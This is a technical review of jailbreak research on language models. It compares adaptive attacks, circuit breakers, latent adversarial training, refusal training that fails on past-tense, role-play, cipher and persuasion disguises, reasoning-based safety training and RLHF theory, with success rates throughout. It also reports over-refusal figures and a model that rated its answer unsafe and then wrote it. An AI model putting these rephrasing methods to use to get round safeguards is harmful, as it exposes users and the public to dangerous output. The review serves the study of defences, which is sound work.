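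Fixed tests and adaptive attacks measure different things. For a given request, let *s*(*x*) be 1 if the prompt *x* gets a harmful answer and 0 if it does not. A fixed test reports *s*(*x*₀) for a prompt *x*₀ chosen in advance. An adaptive attack tries to find the maximum of *s*(*x*) over all the prompts it can reach, which is 1 if any of them works. A defence can therefore block nearly every prompt in a collection and still leave, for most requests, some other prompt that succeeds. The fixed prompts were also fairly weak, since two-thirds of them failed on the ordinary model.

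The contrast between 4% and 44% exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because the tests also used different harmful requests and different methods of judging the answers. Wang and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that labels answers safe or unsafe, while Sabbaghi and colleagues used HarmBench's judge and then checked by hand. Zou and colleagues' original tests allow a cleaner comparison, because they used HarmBench requests and one judge throughout. Jailbreaks written in advance by people succeeded on 0% of requests against the RR version of Llama-3-8B and 6.8% against the RR version of Mistral-7B. PAIR, which adapts its prompts, reached 7.5% and 23.3%. The gap is smaller, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more often on both models.

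Adversarial Reasoning reports no figure comparable to LAT's 2%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran PAIR against their LAT version of Llama-3-8B, and it succeeded on 3.3% of requests, compared with 8.9% for the ordinary model. They also found some jailbreaks by hand, though this was relatively difficult. LAT may be more robust than RR, but nobody in these studies searched as hard for LAT's weaknesses as for RR's.

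Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) searched much harder in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They fitted a strong adaptive attack to each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Most then failed more than 90% of the time, and circuit breakers failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests. The measured failure rate of circuit breakers had been a few per cent in their developers' tests and rose as attackers became more persistent, although the studies did not all use the same set-up.

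Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image classifiers, where training against ready-made attacks did not produce lasting robustness, but training against attacks continually optimised against the current model did, at least to the kind of attack used. R2D2 closely fits this pattern, since its attack strings were updated throughout training and the model became robust to attacks of that type.

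### Rehearsing too few kinds of failure

If a model is robust only to the attacks it was trained on, a developer could try to broaden that training. Two teams proposed this in 2026, but they disagree about what to broaden.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that the prompts used in adversarial training are too narrow. Adversarial training aims for a low average loss over natural language when an attacker makes the worst possible small change to each input. Developers can only average over a finite dataset, and they put much more effort into finding the worst change to each example than into covering the language. A model may therefore resist an elaborate attack but fail when somebody translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues' remedy, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second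 language model to generate varied prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer, then trains against internal changes as LAT does.

The past tense is a weak example for some methods. When Wang and colleagues tested a fixed set of past-tense requests, the RR and LAT models each gave unsafe answers to only 2% of them. The general point still holds, because results on a fixed set are weak evidence of what a search could find.

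*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) argued that training is narrow because the model rehearses too few kinds of harmful behaviour. LAT usually pushes the model towards one predefined harmful answer at a time, so the simulated failures resemble one another. DAT varies the prompts but still aims for fixed answers. Real jailbreaks produce several kinds of failure, including direct compliance, role-play, code and replies in another language.

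Their method therefore specifies no harmful answer. It looks for a set of internal changes that each have a large effect on the model's later processing, and whose effects differ from one another. If *c*₁ to *c*ₖ are the average effects and *C* is the matrix with these as its columns, the method maximises the nuclear norm of *C*, which is the sum of its singular values. This quantity obeys

‖*C*‖\* ≤ ‖*c*₁‖ + … + ‖*c*ₖ‖

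and the two sides are equal only when all the effects are at right angles to each other. The norm is thus large when the effects are both strong and distinct. The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under every change in the set, while its answers to harmless requests stay close to the original model's.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three open models under seven attacks. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The first three columns give StrongREJECT scores, here on a scale of 0 to 100, not success rates. CodeChameleon is an attack that recasts requests as code. The last column gives over-refusal, the percentage of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused.

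| Training | Mean of seven attacks | TAP | CodeChameleon | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| LAT | 6.6 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| DAT | 6.3 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
| Target-free | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |

The largest gain was against CodeChameleon, which LAT and DAT had barely weakened. This supports the argument, because code was one of the behaviours the new method produced without instruction. The other two models showed the same pattern. Over-refusal on Llama-3-8B was lower than with LAT or DAT but still nearly twice the original rate.

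The improvement over DAT was much smaller against TAP, at one to three points on each model. TAP is the attack in this set most like Adversarial Reasoning, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

Chen and colleagues also tried to show that variety caused the improvement. Training the Qwen2.5-7B model with the 64 most dissimilar changes from a pool of 512 worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than LAT's single targeted change. Changes beyond those 64 therefore added little, but the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of number, because it had no group of 64 similar changes for comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding changes to a model's internal state, as LAT also does, explores only nearby states, and that real jailbreaks may put the model in states that no such addition reaches.

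## Refusal training tested on disguises it had not seen

RR, LAT and the newer forms of adversarial training all add something to ordinary refusal training. To test how well ordinary refusal training works by itself, researchers need to know exactly which harmful requests a model was trained to refuse, and companies seldom publish that. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) therefore did the refusal training themselves in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, the final version of *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*.

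The experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the base versions of Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. There were two training datasets. The smaller one contained 800 harmful requests, stated plainly and paired with refusals, and 2,500 ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The larger one contained 5,000 of the first kind and 30,000 of the second. GPT-4o wrote the answers and the refusals.

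The test used 200 plain harmful requests from other datasets and four kinds of disguised prompt: 200 role-play prompts, 200 cipher prompts that also use role-play, 100 past-tense prompts and 50 persuasion prompts. Each model generated one answer per prompt, with the most probable token selected at each step, and Llama-Guard-3 judged the answers. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

| Test prompts | 8B, smaller dataset | 8B, larger dataset | 70B, smaller dataset | 70B, larger dataset |
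|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.5 | 3.5 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| Role-play | 31.5 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Cipher | 50.0 | 58.0 | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 | 69.0 | 40.0 |
| Persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |

After training on 5,000 harmful requests, the 8B model refused nearly all the plain test requests but answered about half the requests in three of the disguises and almost all of those that used persuasion. The 70B model did no better overall. The plain test requests were also new to the models, so they had not just memorised which requests to refuse.

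These rates come from a training recipe that is limited by commercial standards. When Wang and colleagues ran the same prompts on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model, the ASR was 1% for plain requests, 2% for role-play, 0% for the cipher, 21% for the past tense and 32% for persuasion. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), persuasion succeeded in 0.4% to 7.6% of attempts on three recent Claude models. The 92% is useful for studying why refusal fails to generalise, but it is weak evidence about current products.

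### More data of the same kind

The larger dataset had about six times as many harmful requests, and training on it made both models better at refusing plain ones. Its effect on disguised requests was mixed. The ASR for role-play rose by 14 points on the 8B model and 15 on the 70B model, while the ASR for past-tense requests fell by 16 and 29. The ASR for persuasion also rose on the 8B model, but the increase was four prompts out of 50 and could be chance. The role-play increases are probably too large to be chance.

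Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. The larger dataset again helped with plain requests, but the attack success rate for the cipher rose by 8.5 to 31.5 points across the three models. Role-play succeeded less often on Gemma and Mistral but more often on Qwen.

The extra refusals may not be what made the models worse at resisting role-play, because other parts of the training data changed too. The helpful examples grew twelvefold, so the harmful share of the data fell from about 24% to 14%. The larger dataset also made the 8B model more capable in some respects, raising its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 8% to 63%. A role-play prompt is an elaborate instruction, and a model that has become better at following instructions may follow that one better too. This would be an example of what Wei and colleagues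 call competing objectives. An experiment that varied only the number of harmful requests could show whether the refusals were responsible, but Wang and colleagues did not run one.

Adding disguised requests to the training data widens its coverage, but how much this helps depends heavily on the attack. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak. The success rate of GPTFuzzer, an attack that varies jailbreak templates written by people, fell from 86% to 6%. The success rate of PAIR, which writes new prompts for each target, fell only from 74% to 67%. WildJailbreak is far more varied than Wang and colleagues' set of 5,000 harmful requests and more than fifty times its size, yet training on it did little to stop an attack that could adapt.

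### The past tense

Changing the tense of a request is one of the slightest disguises, since it adds no character, story or code. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion studied it in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*. They took 100 harmful requests, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one in the past tense up to 20 times, and counted a success if any rewrite got a harmful answer. The table gives the ASR in per cent for six of the models they tested, with past-tense results from two judges.

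| Target model | Plain request, GPT-4 judging | Past tense, GPT-4 judging | Past tense, Llama-3-70B judging | Future tense, GPT-4 judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 65 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 | 74 | 47 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 74 | 51 | 59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 25 | 5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 56 | 94 |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the gap, because a single rewrite per request succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. But the judges disagree a good deal. One reason may be that a question about how people once did something can be a real question about history, so a judge has to decide whether an answer is a historical account or a set of instructions.

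GPT-4o was newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo but no safer against requests rephrased in the past tense. With Llama-3-70B judging, the rephrasing succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o. GCG strings computed on another model also succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 1% against GPT-4o. GCG was already a known attack, while nobody had yet published the past-tense one.

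On most models, putting a request in the past tense worked almost every time for hacking or fraud, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more words that trigger a refusal in any tense. If so, the models were relying partly on vocabulary.

To see whether training could close the gap, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. When refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the ASR fell from 74% to 24%, and over-refusal, measured on 100 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the ASR was zero and over-refusal was 22%. At 30%, over-refusal was 61%. The number of refusals stayed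 the same, while the number of ordinary conversations fell from roughly 19,000 at the 2% setting to about 900 at the 30% setting.

So training on past-tense examples fixed the model's weakness to past-tense requests, including ones that were not in the training data. A few hundred targeted examples achieved more than the thousands of plain requests that Wang and colleagues used, although GPT-3.5 Turbo already had OpenAI's safety training and Wang's models started with none. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the fine-tuned model on other disguises, so it is unclear whether it had become better at recognising harmful requests in general or had learned to refuse one more form of wording. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports that past-tense rewording still gets round refusals in recent image generators, though the paper gives inconsistent success rates.

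### Shortcuts

Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to generalise to the refusals used in training. Standard refusals use much the same few words whatever the request, so a model can learn to produce them by detecting any feature that the harmful training requests share. That feature might be the harm, but it might also be a blunt opening, a certain length or certain words. They call this training signal under-specified because several rules would satisfy it equally well.

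The library assistant has the same problem. Its few hundred training questions are all direct requests for an ending, so the rules "refuse direct questions about endings" and "refuse whenever the answer would give away an ending" produce the same behaviour on all of them. The library wants the assistant to learn the second rule, but the training can't favour it, and the first is easier to learn.

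Training on disguised requests can teach a model the opposite shortcut, which is to refuse prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, as happened in *WildTeaming at Scale*. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two small Llama 3 chat models on the disguised requests that had most often led those models to give harmful answers. The attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% and 20.1% to between 1% and 3%, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced these refusals to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one, but raised the ASR by two to six points.

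Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of shortcuts in the 8B model's internal representations. They recorded the model's internal state for each prompt and plotted the prompts as points using principal component analysis, a standard method for reducing long lists of numbers to the few combinations that vary most. Plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from the harmless ones, but disguised harmful requests were mixed in with the harmless prompts. In models trained with RR or LAT, both plain and disguised harmful requests were clearly separate from the harmless ones. The pattern was similar at all four layers they examined.

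The plots are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. Points that overlap in a plot may be far apart in the thousands of dimensions it leaves out. The comparison with RR and LAT is also uneven, because those models started from Meta's finished chat model, which already refused most of the disguised prompts. And the plots don't show whether a model misses the harm in a disguised request or recognises it and answers anyway.

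Earlier studies had found that refusal training in English carries over quite well to other languages, yet it carries over poorly between tenses, which seems a much smaller change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also look to representations to explain this difference. They suggest that a model represents a sentence and its translation in nearly the same way, but has to represent past and present differently to use them correctly. They did not test this, but it agrees with Angell and colleagues' finding that models which represent text alike tend to share jailbreaks.

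### What the error bound proves

Wang and colleagues support their account with a result from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that learn from one kind of data and then meet another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved it in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006) for classifiers, which sort inputs into two classes. Wang and colleagues state it informally for a model *M*:

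ε_test(*M*) ≤ ε_train(*M*) + *d*_M(*p*_train, *p*_test) + λ

- ε_test(*M*) is the error rate on the test prompts, which here means the ASR on disguised requests.
- ε_train(*M*) is the error rate on prompts like those in training, here the ASR on plain requests.
- *d*_M(*p*_train, *p*_test) measures how far apart the training and test prompts are in the model's representations.
- λ is the lowest total error, on training and test prompts together, that any single rule could achieve using those representations.

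The full theorem adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating an error rate from a limited sample, and this term shrinks as the sample grows.

To prove the bound, let *h* be the rule that the model learned and *h*\* the rule that achieves λ. If *h* is wrong about a disguised prompt, then either *h*\* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so the error of *h* on disguised prompts is at most the error of *h*\* there plus the rate at which they disagree there. Let *d* be the largest difference, for any pair of rules, between their rates of disagreement on disguised and plain prompts. Then *h* and *h*\* disagree on disguised prompts at most *d* more often than on plain ones. They can disagree on a plain prompt only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on plain prompts is at most the sum of their errors on those prompts. The error of *h* on disguised prompts is therefore at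 most its error on plain prompts, plus *d*, plus λ, which is the sum of the errors of *h*\* on plain and disguised prompts.

The bound therefore implies that a model will refuse most disguised requests if it refuses plain ones, represents both in much the same way, and could in principle handle both with one rule. A model with a large *d* may still refuse most disguised requests, since the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

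In an experiment that illustrates this, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to label parts of speech in financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the distance between the two kinds of text was 1.80 out of a maximum of 2. This put the ceiling on the error above 100%, making it useless, but the program mislabelled only 25% of the words. With randomly combined features, the distance fell to 0.22, but the error rose to 56% because the program could no longer learn the task well even on financial news. A third set of features kept both the distance and the training error low, and the program mislabelled 22% of the words in the biomedical abstracts.

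The first term, ε_train, can't explain much of what happened to the Llama models. Wang and colleagues suggest that more training data improves generalisation by reducing this term. On the 8B model, the larger dataset reduced the ASR on plain requests by four points, which lowers the upper bound by the same amount, but the ASR for the past tense fell by 16 points. Reducing the remaining 3.5% ASR on plain requests to zero would hardly change the upper bound for persuasion, which must be above 92%, so nearly all of the gap must come from the other two terms.

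λ depends on the model's representations, which safety training changes, as well as on its capacity. Wang and colleagues treat λ as an irreducible quantity set by capacity and concentrate on *d*. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the training error and the distance are both zero, yet the classifier misclassifies every test input.

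The inputs are points on a line. Training points lie between −1 and 0, labelled 0 in the left half and 1 in the right half. Test points lie between 1 and 2, labelled 1 in the left half and 0 in the right half. A rule that gives label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 gets every point right, so λ is 0. Suppose a representation now moves the training points one unit to the right and the test points one unit to the left. Both sets now cover 0 to 1 and look identical, but their labels are reversed. Any rule that gets all the training points right therefore gets all the test points wrong, and λ rises to 1.

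Similarly, making disguised and plain harmful requests look alike inside a model does not necessarily make it safer. The representation must also separate harmful requests from harmless ones written in the same style. This is hard to check for a disguise that nobody has invented yet because, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out, measuring λ usually requires some labelled examples from the test domain.

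The analogy is loose in other ways. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero on both kinds of prompt, so a bound on ASR does not measure over-refusal. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of test prompts, so it does not cover adaptive attacks. Wang and colleagues judged *d* from their plots and did not calculate it. The bound can help sort the possible causes of their results, but evidence for any one cause has to come from elsewhere.

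### Safe replies among 64 samples

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a refusal-trained model lacks the ability to handle disguised requests, or has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it. They had each model answer every prompt *N* times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted an attack as failed if at least one answer was safe. Jailbreak researchers usually do the reverse, counting an attack as successful if at least one of many answers is harmful. The table gives the results in per cent for the 8B model trained on the larger dataset.

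| Disguise | One answer | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 45.5 | 20.5 | 5.0 |
| Cipher | 58.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Past tense | 50.0 | 32.0 | 20.0 |
| Persuasion | 92.0 | 64.0 | 32.0 |

The 70B model needed more samples, and its rates with 128 samples were between 13% and 35%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have enough latent safety knowledge, but that refusal training does not consistently bring it out.

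The numbers are weaker evidence of safety than they look, because a model passes the test on a prompt if even one of its 64 answers is safe. Suppose that each answer is safe with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of passing is then 1 − (1 − *q*)^64, which is about 96% for *q* = 0.05. A model that gave a harmful answer 19 times out of 20 would therefore almost always pass. Even with *q* = 0.01, it would pass nearly half the time. The test shows that the model can give safe replies to most of these prompts, but doesn't show how likely it is to do so.

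Sixteen of the 50 persuasion prompts still produced no safe answer in 64 attempts. If *q* had been 5% for one of these prompts, it would have produced no safe answer only about 4% of the time, so *q* was probably below 5% for most of them.

A safe reply does not necessarily show that the model detected harm, because Llama-Guard-3 can also label a confused or irrelevant answer safe. Sampling 64 answers to harmless prompts and counting the stray refusals would have been a useful control, as would running the same test on a model with no refusal training, but Wang and colleagues report neither. A company also could not use the procedure as a defence on its own, because it would need a classifier to pick out the safe answer, and that classifier could block the harmful answers directly.

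### Training on reasoning

If short refusals encourage shortcuts, a developer could train the model to learn more than a refusal. Wang and colleagues' method, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), uses the same plain harmful requests as before but changes the answers.

They first put a set of guidelines in front of each request and had GPT-4o respond. The guidelines told it to work through the request in steps, comment on its own reasoning, score each step for safety from 0 to 1, and take the scores into account in its final answer. One model then checked that the reasoning followed the guidelines, another checked that the final answer was a refusal, and Wang and colleagues discarded responses that failed either check. Finally they removed the guidelines and trained the Llama model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. If *x* is the request, *T* the reasoning and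 *y* the final answer, the training raises the probability

*p*(*T*, *y* | *x*) = *p*(*T* | *x*) × *p*(*y* | *x*, *T*)

The second factor is the refusal, which now depends on both the request and what the model has written about it. Users see only *y*.

The next table compares the two kinds of training on the larger dataset, with the ASR in per cent. PAIR had 60 attempts at each of 50 requests.

| Test prompts | 8B, refusals | 8B, SRG | 70B, refusals | 70B, SRG |
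|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Role-play | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Cipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |
| PAIR | 96 | 68 | 94 | 58 |

The harmful requests were the same in both cases, so the improvement must come from the new answers. This supports the idea that a model can learn to resist disguises without training on any, and it is better evidence than the sampling test. Persuasion and PAIR still succeeded often. When Wang and colleagues added further guidelines, on things such as the user's intent and the historical context, the success rate on the 8B model fell from 44% to 30% for persuasion and from 17% to 12% for the past-tense attack.

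Reasoning alone worked much better against the cipher than against role-play. In a test with the smaller dataset, an 8B model trained on step-by-step reasoning without the comments and scores answered 30% of the role-play prompts harmfully, compared with 31.5% after ordinary refusal training. On the cipher, reasoning alone cut the ASR from 50% to 2.5%. For role-play, adding the comments and scores lowered the rate to 11%, and requiring the final answer to follow the scores lowered it to 4.5%. Without that requirement, one model gave its planned answer a safety score of 0.0 and then wrote the harmful answer.

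The method's success also depended on which model wrote the reasoning, which complicates the claim about latent knowledge. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote it instead of GPT-4o, attacks on the 8B model succeeded 17.5% of the time with role-play and 64% with persuasion. With a 32B DeepSeek reasoning model, the rates were 37% and 80%, and even plain requests succeeded 18% of the time. If the training only drew out what the Llama model already knew, the choice of teacher should matter less. Some of the improvement probably came from GPT-4o's judgement or from cleaner examples.

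The gains were smaller on a model that a company had already safety-trained. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SRG reduced the ASR for past-tense attacks from 21% to 6%, but for persuasion attacks only from 32% to 26%, a difference of three prompts. RR and LAT did better on both. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this gap in the earlier version of their paper and attributed it to their narrow choice of guidelines. Over-refusal increased modestly, with the SRG model answering 92% of the harmless requests in a standard test, compared with 95% for the original model and 80% for the LAT version.

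*Reasoned Safety Alignment* also compares better answers with more data. Its method checks a draft answer, on the idea that harm is easier to see there than in a disguised request. A model trained this way on about 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak resisted several attacks better than one trained on the full 262,000 with ordinary answers. Adding examples from three other attacks, for a total of 80,000, gave more protection against two attacks that the training data did not include. PAIR, one of the three added attacks, then succeeded on 30% of requests against the Llama model, compared with 67% after ordinary training on WildJailbreak. The success rate of TAP, which was not among the added attacks, also fell, from 40% to 15%.

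Wang and colleagues read the PAIR attacks that had worked, noticed that most involved an invented role or scenario, and wrote a one-sentence guideline telling the model to stay alert to safety even in a fictional situation. They placed it before each prompt at test time, without retraining the model. The ASR fell from 68% to 14% on the 8B model trained with SRG, and from 58% to 4% on the 70B model.

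Because the guideline was written in response to successful attacks and tested on the same kind of attack, the result shows how well a patch works, not how well the models resist unseen disguises. The comparison with models trained only to refuse is more informative. With the guideline added, the attack success rate stayed at 96% on the 8B model and fell from 94% to 84% on the 70B model. The warning helped these models much less than it helped the models trained to reason about safety, but even for the latter, someone first had to identify the trick and write the warning.

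## What RLHF leaves unconstrained: theory and a test on gpt-oss-20b

Wang and colleagues trained their models by imitation alone. Commercial chat models usually go through RLHF or DPO as well, but the formula that RLHF maximises does not guarantee that these stages teach anything more general than a stock refusal.

### The objective

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, writes the objective for safety training by reinforcement learning in its standard form:

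*J*(π) = E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β E[KL(π(· | *x*) ‖ π₀(· | *x*))]

- *x* is a prompt from the training set, and *y* is an answer that the model π writes to it.
- *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, usually a reward model's score for that answer.
- E is an average over the training prompts and the model's answers to them.
- π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that SFT produced.
- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they move apart.
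- β sets how much the model loses for moving away from its starting point.

Both averages cover only the training prompts. Suppose the library trains its assistant this way, with a reward of 1 for a refusal, 0 for revealing the ending, and β = 0.1. The starting model refuses half of the direct questions and 2% of the essay requests. Training could produce a "narrow" model that refuses 99% of direct questions but still only 2% of essay requests, or a "broad" model that refuses 99% of both. On direct questions, both models have an average reward of 0.99 and a divergence of 0.637, so both score 0.99 − 0.1 × 0.637, or about 0.926.

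| Model | Score if training has no essay requests | Score if 10% of training prompts are essay requests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.500 | 0.452 |
| Narrow | 0.926 | 0.836 |
| Broad | 0.926 | 0.894 |

With no essay requests in training, the narrow and broad models score exactly the same. The divergence penalty does not separate them either, because it too applies only to training prompts. The library could get either model, depending on how training generalises. Learning to refuse direct questions changes weights that the model also uses for essay requests, and the objective does not control how those changes affect its responses to them.

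DPO does not change the argument. Its loss, for a preferred answer *y*₊ and a rejected answer *y*₋, is

−E[log σ(β log(π(*y*₊ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *x*)) − β log(π(*y*₋ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *x*)))]

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This average also covers only the prompts in the training pairs, and the same is true of the SFT loss. RLHF does have one advantage, which is that it scores answers the model has just written, so it can penalise harmful answers that nobody thought to include in a dataset. Standard DPO learns from answers collected beforehand. But that advantage widens the range of answers in training, not the range of prompts.

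### When the reward model is wrong

A developer can add disguised requests to the training prompts, but the reward model, which also learned from limited data, must then judge the answers. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which the reward model should score the better one higher, and altered them in 28 ways that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrases, typing errors and well-known jailbreak prompts. On the safety pairs, the accuracy of a conventionally trained reward model fell from 84.6% to 75.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Jailbreaks were only some of the alterations, so the figure does not isolate their effect.

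Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. Its accuracy on safety pairs fell by only 5.8 points, from 78.9% to 73.1%, but it started lower than the conventional model and ended slightly below it. A later reward model designed for robustness, in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), got 69.81% of the altered pairs right across all subjects, the best result among models of its type in that comparison.

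These errors matter more in training than in testing. If the reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal, RLHF makes the harmful answer more likely.

### Is jailbreaking unavoidable?

The RLHF objective does not determine how a model behaves on unseen prompts. Two theoretical papers go further and argue that attackers can still elicit harmful behaviour the model learned in pretraining.

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide a prompt into a concept and a query, roughly the core intent and the wording around it. They first show that a model that imitates its pretraining text well will also imitate the harmful parts. They then ask what an attacker can do after safety training by changing the query while keeping the concept. They count the model as jailbroken if the total probability of harmful answers reaches a threshold *p*. This threshold can be small because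 an attacker needs only about 1/*p* attempts to get one harmful answer.

Their result rests on three assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query changes only their probabilities.
- After safety training, the model still gives mostly meaningful answers, and the harmful ones from pretraining remain possible.
- The attacker can find a query that moves the model's answer probabilities a distance ε towards the harmful region.

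The attacker then succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − γₛ × (1 − Φ(*a* + ε√(*n* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of possible answers, *a* rises with the number of harmful ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The probability is over the models that training might produce. γₛ measures how densely those models fill the region more than ε away from harm, compared with an even spread.

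The theorem, which Su and colleagues call "Jailbreak is unavoidable", allows for an exception. Suppose the expression inside Φ equals 1, so that Φ is about 0.84. If γₛ is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 84% of the time. If safety training has concentrated the models far from harm and γₛ is 10, the lower bound is about −0.6, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the attacker any success. Su and colleagues acknowledge this condition, but argue that it is hard to meet because a harmful request has many possible harmful answers and developers can write only a limited number of safe ones.

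The theorem depends most on the third assumption. It takes as given how far a disguise can move a model's answers, which jailbreak experiments try to measure. If refusal generalised so well that no wording moved the answers much, ε would be small and the guarantee would weaken. If the second assumption failed because training had removed the harmful answers, no rewording could bring them back and the theorem would not apply. The first assumption is doubtful for some disguises, such as the past tense, where the reworded prompt may be a real historical question with different answers. Su and colleagues would treat such wording as part of the concept.

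They blame the divergence penalty for keeping harmful answers possible. The model that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies

π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

so any answer that had some probability at the start keeps some. That probability can be tiny, though. In the library example, the best possible model would reveal the ending in reply to a direct question about once in 22,000 attempts. Nor would removing the penalty make harmful answers impossible, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text.

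As a remedy, Su and colleagues change the penalty so that, for a harmful prompt, it measures divergence from the starting model's response to a safer version of that prompt. Using this penalty in DPO reduced the average ASR on HarmBench, over plain requests and ten attacks, from 42.0% to 37.0%. The improvement is modest, and the theory does not predict its size.

In *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim, which they call "ethical drift". They treat SFT, RLHF and DPO as versions of one procedure that combines a loss on the safety training data with a penalty for departing from the pretrained model. In their main theorem, safety training multiplies the pretrained model's probabilities by a factor that favours safe answers, but only for inputs that the training covers. On all other inputs, the model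 reverts to its pretrained behaviour.

Lian and colleagues' proof assumes that the safety constraint disappears on inputs that safety training doesn't cover, because the loss has no safety term for them. But all prompts pass through the same weights, so training on one prompt can change the answer to another. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, training on plain harmful requests alone made disguised ones somewhat less successful, so the training did generalise, though poorly.

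Lian and colleagues also argue that the pull towards pretrained behaviour persists on inputs that safety training doesn't cover, even after the safety pressure has gone. That is plausible if the penalty is on changes to the weights, as in their description of SFT. It does not follow for RLHF, because their formula averages the divergence only over the training prompts.

A second theorem gives a minimum risk of harm on uncovered inputs:

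risk ≥ ½ × max(0, *R* − γΔΩ)

*R* is the pretrained model's risk, γ is the weight of the penalty, Δ is an upper limit on how far training moved the weights, and Ω measures how strongly the penalty pulls. If *R* is 0.6 and the product γΔΩ is 0.4, the minimum is 0.1. If the product is 0.6 or more, the minimum is zero, and the theorem no longer implies any remaining harm. Without the assumption of zero generalisation, the argument supports only the conclusion that safety training covers a small part of what a model can read, and that its effect elsewhere is uncertain.

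### The test on gpt-oss-20b

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, for this failure. They reasoned that a model might learn to resist known jailbreak techniques individually but not in combination, because no training set could cover every combination. They combined up to three familiar techniques for framing a request, and report that the ASR rose from 14.3% for individual techniques to 71.4% for combinations.

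These percentages correspond to one and five of the seven categories of harm tested. A single technique breached one category, the three pairs breached two, three and five, and all three techniques together breached five.

The paper's text describes a different measure. It gives ten prompts per category, 70 in all, and defines the ASR as the share of responses with harmful content. The same percentages could come from 10 and 50 responses out of 70, but it is very unlikely that all five results would be multiples of ten responses by chance. The results therefore probably count categories, and Shida and colleagues do not explain how many harmful answers it took to breach a category. If one harmful answer was enough, the 71.4% could represent as few as five harmful answers out of 70.

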